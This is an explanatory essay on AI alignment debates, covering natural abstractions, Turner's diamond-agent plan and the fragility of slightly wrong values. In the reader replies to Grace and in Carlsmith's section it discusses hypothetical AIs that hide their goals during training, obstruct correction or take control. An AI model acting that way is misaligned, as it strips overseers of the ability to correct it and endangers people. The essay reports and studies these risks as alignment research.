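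One commenter asked whether the conflicting influences in such an agent would eventually combine into a single measure of value that the agent maximizes. Turner agreed that this would happen in a wide range of such agents, but considered it a fairly mild claim. Turner thinks an agent that already cares about diamonds will protect that value as it changes, and won't adopt a way of thinking that would lead it to fool itself. That would preserve whatever concept the agent had at the time, whether or not its makers intended it.

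Turner's plan for training such an agent is to reward a pretrained model whenever it collects diamonds. Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the plan and objected to an earlier step. He expects the training to produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, because training only on diamonds would teach it little about thinking. Developers could add tasks that require more thought, but then the rewards would no longer be only for diamonds, and the robot might come to value other things too.

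### How Wentworth's position changed

Wentworth has since distinguished human values from their inputs, the things people care about. In the discussion of *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was confident that inputs such as trees, cars and other people are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

One commenter went further and said that Wentworth had disavowed the claim that there is a natural abstraction for human values. Wentworth replied that the essay had explained the distinction badly, and claimed to be agnostic about values themselves. In another comment, Wentworth said that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim about inputs, and raised the estimate to at least 85%. But in the essay, the 70% is for a simple representation of human values. Whatever Wentworth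 meant in 2020, the later claim is weaker, and it gives no strong reason to expect the AI to have the one concept the plan needs.

Another participant in that discussion suggested that part of the plan might still work. Most alien civilizations would probably have a concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body until they met humans. Human values could be like the human shape, a concept that any AI would form once it had to deal with people, even if no AI would come to hold those values by itself. That would be enough for retargeting, which needs only the concept. But the participant also expected several valid ways to define one person's values, and more ways to combine those of many people.

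In 2024, Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that he saw about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI systems will use alien concepts. If so, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms would be very long, and developers would need very high precision to install it as a goal.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI may well have concepts similar to ours for things like electrons, but that its concepts should differ more from ours when they depend on the thinker. For example, an AI with no sense of effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". Yudkowsky thinks human values also depend on the thinker. Wentworth agreed that many of them do, because people care about their own feelings and about having some control over their future. Another commenter answered that an AI would still need a concept of human values, including the values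 people fail to live up to, in order to predict people. Similarly, someone predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem does better by knowing the right answer.

Yudkowsky also doubted that training could reliably give an AI any goal its builders intended, and guessed that this was his larger disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that they hardly disagreed about this, and gave retargeting the search as one example of an alternative to hope for. The second stage of the 2020 plan relies on such training, though Wentworth never gave it good odds.

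### Agreement that depends on how the AI was trained

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, compares shared concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which are similar partly because both animals have a spine. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look very different. The match between an AI's concepts and ours could likewise depend on conditions that further training changes.

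On this view, agreement among today's AI systems is poor evidence that a concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, because similar networks trained on similar human writing would agree whether or not the concept is natural. Natural latents would explain some of the agreement, where the world itself has a stable summary, but they wouldn't determine which concepts a given learner uses or whether it keeps them when its training changes.

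The essay applies this to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that has led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If training has found one, people could more safely hand important decisions to AI systems, and might even do harm by retraining those systems towards narrower goals. But if the match between the model's concept and the human one is fragile, the model could be genuinely good now and fail once someone optimizes hard for its idea of goodness. The essay therefore raises a concern about adding more reinforcement learning after a model has learned from human writing, since that changes the pressures that produced the match.

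Readers disagreed about how much the two hypotheses differ. One argued that nearly all learners share the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, but guessed that different kinds of agent will not reliably share the human concept of "good". Another suggested that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so all human cultures might share them while intelligent insects living in colonies might not. A third objected that instincts and concepts are separate, since people are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless but understand both ideas.

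One commenter proposed comparing two learners by training one on the other's labels and checking whether it handles new cases the same way. This could show that two systems have different concepts of goodness even though they agree on all the training examples. It would work best if the new cases included those each system rates highest, because a search found errors in image classifiers that ordinary photographs didn't reveal.

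## A long future steered by slightly wrong values

Wentworth warns that a superintelligence with a slightly wrong target would mean "game over." This warning assumes that values close to ours, optimized hard enough, would produce a future worth little to us. Writers on AI risk call this assumption value fragility. It matters most if an AI comes to control the distant future and nobody can correct it.

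### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2009

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes the future, the future will contain "almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.) He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects we couldn't understand, but he thinks only something with values descended from ours would bring it about.

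The best-known example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. A second mind might want the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

An intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, because the usefulness of trying new things justifies only a limited amount of exploration. Suppose an agent has a million occasions to fill, and the quality of each new experience is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it must decide in advance how many experiences to try before repeating the best one, it should try about 1,400 and spend more than 99.8% of its time on repetition. With a hundred times as many occasions, it should try only about ten times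 as many experiences. Human boredom leads people to explore more than this, because they want novelty for its own sake.

*What is human morals and metamorals?*, a page of comments on the essay, includes several objections to its argument. The economist Robin Hanson had read all of Yudkowsky's supporting posts and still disagreed, asking whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that it looks lucky only because we judge the result by the values it gave us. Another commenter compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the chess computer Deep Blue's evaluation function, arguing that someone who knew the aim was to win could discard them all and build an equally good player. The reply was that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 things for their own sake, winning without them would be no consolation. That seems right for things like friendship,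 but some human desires may be only means to others, and losing those would matter less.

Yudkowsky claimed that omitting any one of several values would ruin the future, not that every error would. People often remember the claim as broader than this. The broader claim is that extreme optimization for any slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless outcomes, and Yudkowsky has sometimes come close to saying this too. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as remarking that if someone began to mutate an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. Yudkowsky's 2009 examples give little support to the broader claim, because each removes one value completely, like the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

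### Grace's doubts

In a 2019 essay, Grace questioned the broader claim. She doubted that learned values would contain such crude omissions, given how well machines learn faces. She also suggested that even a written description might be quite close to human values if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, instead of one writer spending an hour imagining how it could go wrong.

The second doubt is about whether an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first values forever, as in the usual stories. If AI systems instead take on more of the world's work gradually, people can modify them, change their roles and build new ones. The outcome then depends on how fast these systems push the world off course and how fast people can correct it.

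Suppose the systems add one point of deviation each year, and people remove a fifth of the existing deviation. The deviation levels off at five points. If people remove only a fiftieth, it levels off at 50, and if they stop correcting, it grows without limit. So the same small mismatch can be tolerable or ruinous, depending on whether people can still correct the deviation as AI systems gain influence.

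Grace points out that this contest is already under way. Companies and political processes often pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them. AI might help either side. Even if AI's values eventually became permanent, they might by then be close enough to human values to produce what we would recognize as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible.

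One reader objected that this reassurance fails if an AI hides its goals during training. Nothing would then keep the hidden goals close to the intended ones, and the AI could obstruct attempts to correct it. Another argued that the arrival of very capable AI may be humanity's last good chance to get AI's values right, so any remaining error could be permanent. Byrnes argued in Grace's favor that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so it could be wrong about many other values without ruining the future.

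### What "slightly wrong" means

Turner thought that Grace and the commenters were debating an incomplete question. Fragility describes how much the value of the outcome changes when something about the starting situation changes a little, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what changes and how the world develops afterwards. Altering how a system learns is different from altering the goal of a finished maximizer, and a maximizer would do more damage with a flawed goal than a quantilizer would. Two people can therefore agree about human values and still disagree about fragility because one expects a sudden takeover and the other expects gradual change.

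Turner also noticed a missing step in the 2009 argument. It doesn't immediately follow that the future will be worthless if nothing optimizes it for human values. Turner suggests filling the gap with the claim that a decent world takes resources, and most other goals are better served by using those resources differently.

How much value is lost when an AI's values are slightly wrong depends on what "slightly" means, as a simple bound that Turner cites shows. Suppose an AI's measure of value is never wrong by more than ε about any possible future, and the AI brings about the future it rates highest. As with reward models, the loss can't exceed the sum of the errors about the chosen future and the truly best one, so here it is at most 2ε. If the best future is worth 1 and ε is 0.01, the AI achieves at least 0.98, however hard it optimizes. Values that are slightly wrong in this strict sense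 therefore aren't fragile. Fragility requires values that are close to ours in some weaker sense, such as agreeing with them in ordinary cases, but badly wrong about a future that the AI can reach.

Wentworth replied to Grace that nobody knows which measure of closeness is relevant. Two descriptions of value may seem nearly the same to people but be far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the reverse. Wentworth later defended omitting the dynamics from the question, because a choice of measure can stand in for them. In a sudden takeover, the relevant measure is probably what the AI considers similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, two outcomes might count as similar if they are equally profitable. Researchers could then study fragility once for each measure and reuse the answer in many scenarios.

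Shah replied that machine learning seems very good at finding useful measures of similarity, since networks learned to see even though nobody could write down rules for vision. Wentworth answered that a measure can be useful for prediction without matching the human one, and that nobody could check whether it matched. An engineer building the world's largest bridge wouldn't rely on the record of smaller bridges without running simulations. Shah was predicting what would happen rather than offering a guarantee, and both came to see this as the main difference between them. Value-targeting plans need something closer to Wentworth's standard if there is only one attempt, but can manage with Shah's if errors can be corrected.

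### How sharply value falls away from the best state

In the discussion with Turner, Wentworth sketched a toy model of when a mismatch is harmful. Call the best possible state of the world the peak. If value changes smoothly near the peak, then for small distances

loss ≈ ½ × (k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …)

Here d₁ is how far the actual outcome is from the peak in the first direction, and k₁ is the curvature, or how sharply value falls in that direction. There is no term proportional to distance alone because the slope at the top of a smooth peak is zero.

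If the curvature is 0.01 in one direction and 100 in another, an outcome that misses the peak by 0.1 loses 0.00005 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, which is 10,000 times as much. To keep the loss below 0.01, the outcome has to be within about 1.4 of the peak in the flat direction but within about 0.014 in the steep one. The mismatch may be harmless if physical or legal limits keep the world from moving in the steep direction.

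This result reverses if we measure the mismatch as an error in slope instead of a distance between peaks. Suppose the slope of the AI's values is too high by 0.1 in each direction, so the AI slightly overrates moving that way. It moves until the downward slope of the human values cancels this error, at a distance of 0.1 divided by k from the human peak.

| Curvature | Loss if the peak is misplaced by 0.1 | Distance moved if the slope is wrong by 0.1 | Loss if the slope is wrong by 0.1 |
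|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

A slope error is more dangerous in the flat direction, because little stops the AI from drifting far. This supports Wentworth's point about distance measures. A designer who knew every curvature would still need to know what kind of error training tends to produce.

Wentworth warned that the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it applies only near the peak, where halving the distance to it cuts the loss by three quarters. Value therefore falls gradually unless the peak is very narrow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommendation system had such a peak, but nobody has shown that human values do. An AI can also lose nearly all the value by ending up far from the peak. One that counts plastic trees as trees ends up far from the ideal forest, and the curvature around that forest has no bearing on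 how good the result is.

### How extreme the optimization has to be

Carlsmith uses extremal Goodhart to reconstruct the closest thing to a general argument that value is fragile. In this argument, two similar sets of values agree about familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where they disagree. Scoring highest by the wrong values is then no evidence that an outcome is good by the right ones. The expected result is therefore only as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

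Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The models of random error partly explain this. If the errors are independent of true value and have heavy enough tails, the true value of the result falls back to the average, but with light-tailed errors it can keep improving. The general argument therefore depends on its assumption about errors in distant parts of the space.

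In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that the standard paperclip maximizer example makes fragility look more obvious than it is. Paperclips are very different from what humans value, so even mild optimization for them produces little that people want. A more relevant case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of these concepts. Such an AI might behave almost as we would like for a long time. Optimization probably has to be somewhat extreme before its choices differ from those of a system with the right concepts, and Carlsmith considers it an open question how extreme.

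Two versions of utilitarianism, one that maximizes average wellbeing and one that maximizes total wellbeing, show how this separation can happen. Suppose an optimizer has 10,000 units of resources to share out, and a person with r units has a wellbeing of √r − 1. If the number of people is fixed, the same distribution is best under both versions. If the optimizer can also choose how many people exist, the average is highest with one person, whose wellbeing is 99, and the total is highest with 2,500 people, each with a wellbeing of 1. The first future has only 4% of the highest possible total, and the second has about 1% of the highest possible average. The two versions lead to different futures here because the optimizer can change the size of the population, and no amount of optimization with a fixed population would have revealed the difference.

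Fragility also doesn't hold for some kinds of values, such as goals that are easy to satisfy. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be happy with a paperclip maximizer's future, although the future they prefer would rate poorly by the maximizer's goal. Values that focus on avoiding harms are robust for a different reason. A person who cares only about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, as long as nothing in it suffers.

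An AI might also care a little about how things go by our standards. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to using all the resources for its own goal, proportionally less to using fewer, and 0.01 to the best human outcome. Suppose also that giving people a share s of the resources achieves a fraction s/(s + 0.000001) of that outcome, so a millionth of the resources achieves half of it. The AI does best by giving people about a ten-thousandth of the resources, which achieves 99% of the best human outcome. But if human value were proportional to resources, the AI would give people nothing. A little care is enough only when what people want takes few resources and the AI understands it well enough to provide it.

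It is unclear whether real AI systems would optimize so intensely. Carlsmith notes that the classic picture assumes an AI that has a single goal, has no constraints on how to achieve it, cares equally about all future times and can use unlimited resources. Any of these assumptions might be false for a real system. Dividing power among several AI systems would not obviously solve the problem, since a universe shared between a staple maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer is not much better than one full of paperclips. One reader replied that living among others rewards cooperative behaviour and makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same important thing.

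If an AI's values differ slightly from ours, a future that people optimize may also be nearly worthless by the AI's standards, which gives it more reason to risk an attempt to take control. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could reduce this incentive. But when taking over would be very easy, it hardly matters how little the AI values the human future, because even a 1% improvement by its standards might be reason enough to take over.

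### The same argument applied to people

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of the futures that Yudkowsky offered as examples of lost value, such as endless repetition of a perfect experience. If they would still approve after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems that agree on ordinary cases but diverge on extreme ones to train lines that run together through the city and end in opposite suburbs. Even utilitarians who all want the most pleasure could disagree about which state of mind is best.

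Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a book has changed their mind. One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that people would converge on the same values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. But he guesses that slightly different versions of the same person would often converge, and he expects many people's ideal futures to be pretty good by other people's standards.

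If that guess is right, some differences in values are benign even under extreme optimization, and the general argument is too broad. An AI's differences might still be harmful, since people share bodies, brains and upbringings that an AI lacks. But defenders of the fragility argument would have to identify which of these shared features makes the differences between people benign, and explain why training on human writing doesn't reproduce it.

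Carlsmith also concludes that much of the danger depends on assuming that any single agent has unchecked power. People have always had different values, and they can live together partly because no one person can rearrange the world alone. A commenter on the essay points out that ordinary population growth adds many people with different values and reduces each person's share of power. Yet most people are probably better off among 8 billion others than they would be among 800 million. Carlsmith replies to this kind of optimism that good values still need enough power behind them to protect them.

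### The arguments of 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on those drives would have no use for people. This argument relies less on fragility than the 2009 essay did. If the drives are as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the mismatch is large, and the future could be lost even if slightly wrong values were harmless.

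*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motivations would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder for people to predict. But it also argues that current systems' good behaviour on inputs unlike their training data is somewhat reassuring. If alien motivations produce that behaviour, their being alien doesn't by itself show that the AI will behave badly in the next new situation. This reassurance is limited, because a superintelligence could reach situations much further from its training data than any tested so far.

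A second argument from the same year does not assume alien drives. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, concludes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value within humanity's reach. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as the outcome if things go better than in 99.99% of possible cases.

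They test this with what they call a common-sense utopia, which could still fall far short even though it has a hundred billion happy, free people, no war, a restored natural world and very little suffering. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilization that fills a galaxy might be worth billions of times more than one that stays in the solar system. If digital minds matter morally, a society that treats them as property could be doing vast harm. If only conscious experience matters, rich lives of learning and friendship waste resources that could have supported simple bliss. But a universe of simple bliss loses nearly all value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves.

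Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If each factor ranges from 0 to 1, small flaws in several of them quickly lower the product, and a single factor near 0 brings the whole product near 0.

| Number of factors | Value if every factor is 0.9 | Level every factor needs for a total of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
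| 20 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.993 |

If nine of ten factors are perfect and one is at 0.05, their product is 0.05 but their average is 0.905. So the conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors rather than adding them, as it did in Neth's two-feature world. The examples make multiplication plausible for a few factors, but they come from rival moral views. Someone who cares only about conscious experience would see no loss in the disappearance of friendship itself, so by the standards of any single view, the future can fail in fewer ways than the whole list suggests. The list is more worrying for people who don't know which view is right and have to choose anyway.

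*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This is a serious gap, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix it, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. It also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have almost none of the value of the best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving.

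Forethought defines how much value a future has by the gambles people should take to get a better one. If a future has less than 60% of the value of a near-best one, people should prefer a 60% chance of the near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to having the lesser future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this isn't intuitively obvious when the lesser future is wonderful. Anyone who would refuse to gamble a common-sense utopia at those odds thinks it has at least 60% of the value of a near-best future. But they argue that such easygoing views are surprisingly hard to state in a plausible form, whether or not the views put an upper limit on value.

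A future can lose most of its possible value without becoming Yudkowsky's dull universe that nobody would miss. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant says that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren. Our own world with all the pain and harm removed might have no more than that. An optimizer could therefore exploit a mismatch in a way that loses most of the value of the best possible future and still leaves people with lives they would be delighted to have.

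People may still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are everywhere because designers aimed for flight. Designers could also learn from crashes and build better aircraft. People might be able to improve an AI with slightly wrong values in the same way while they can still correct it, but not once its values have become permanent.
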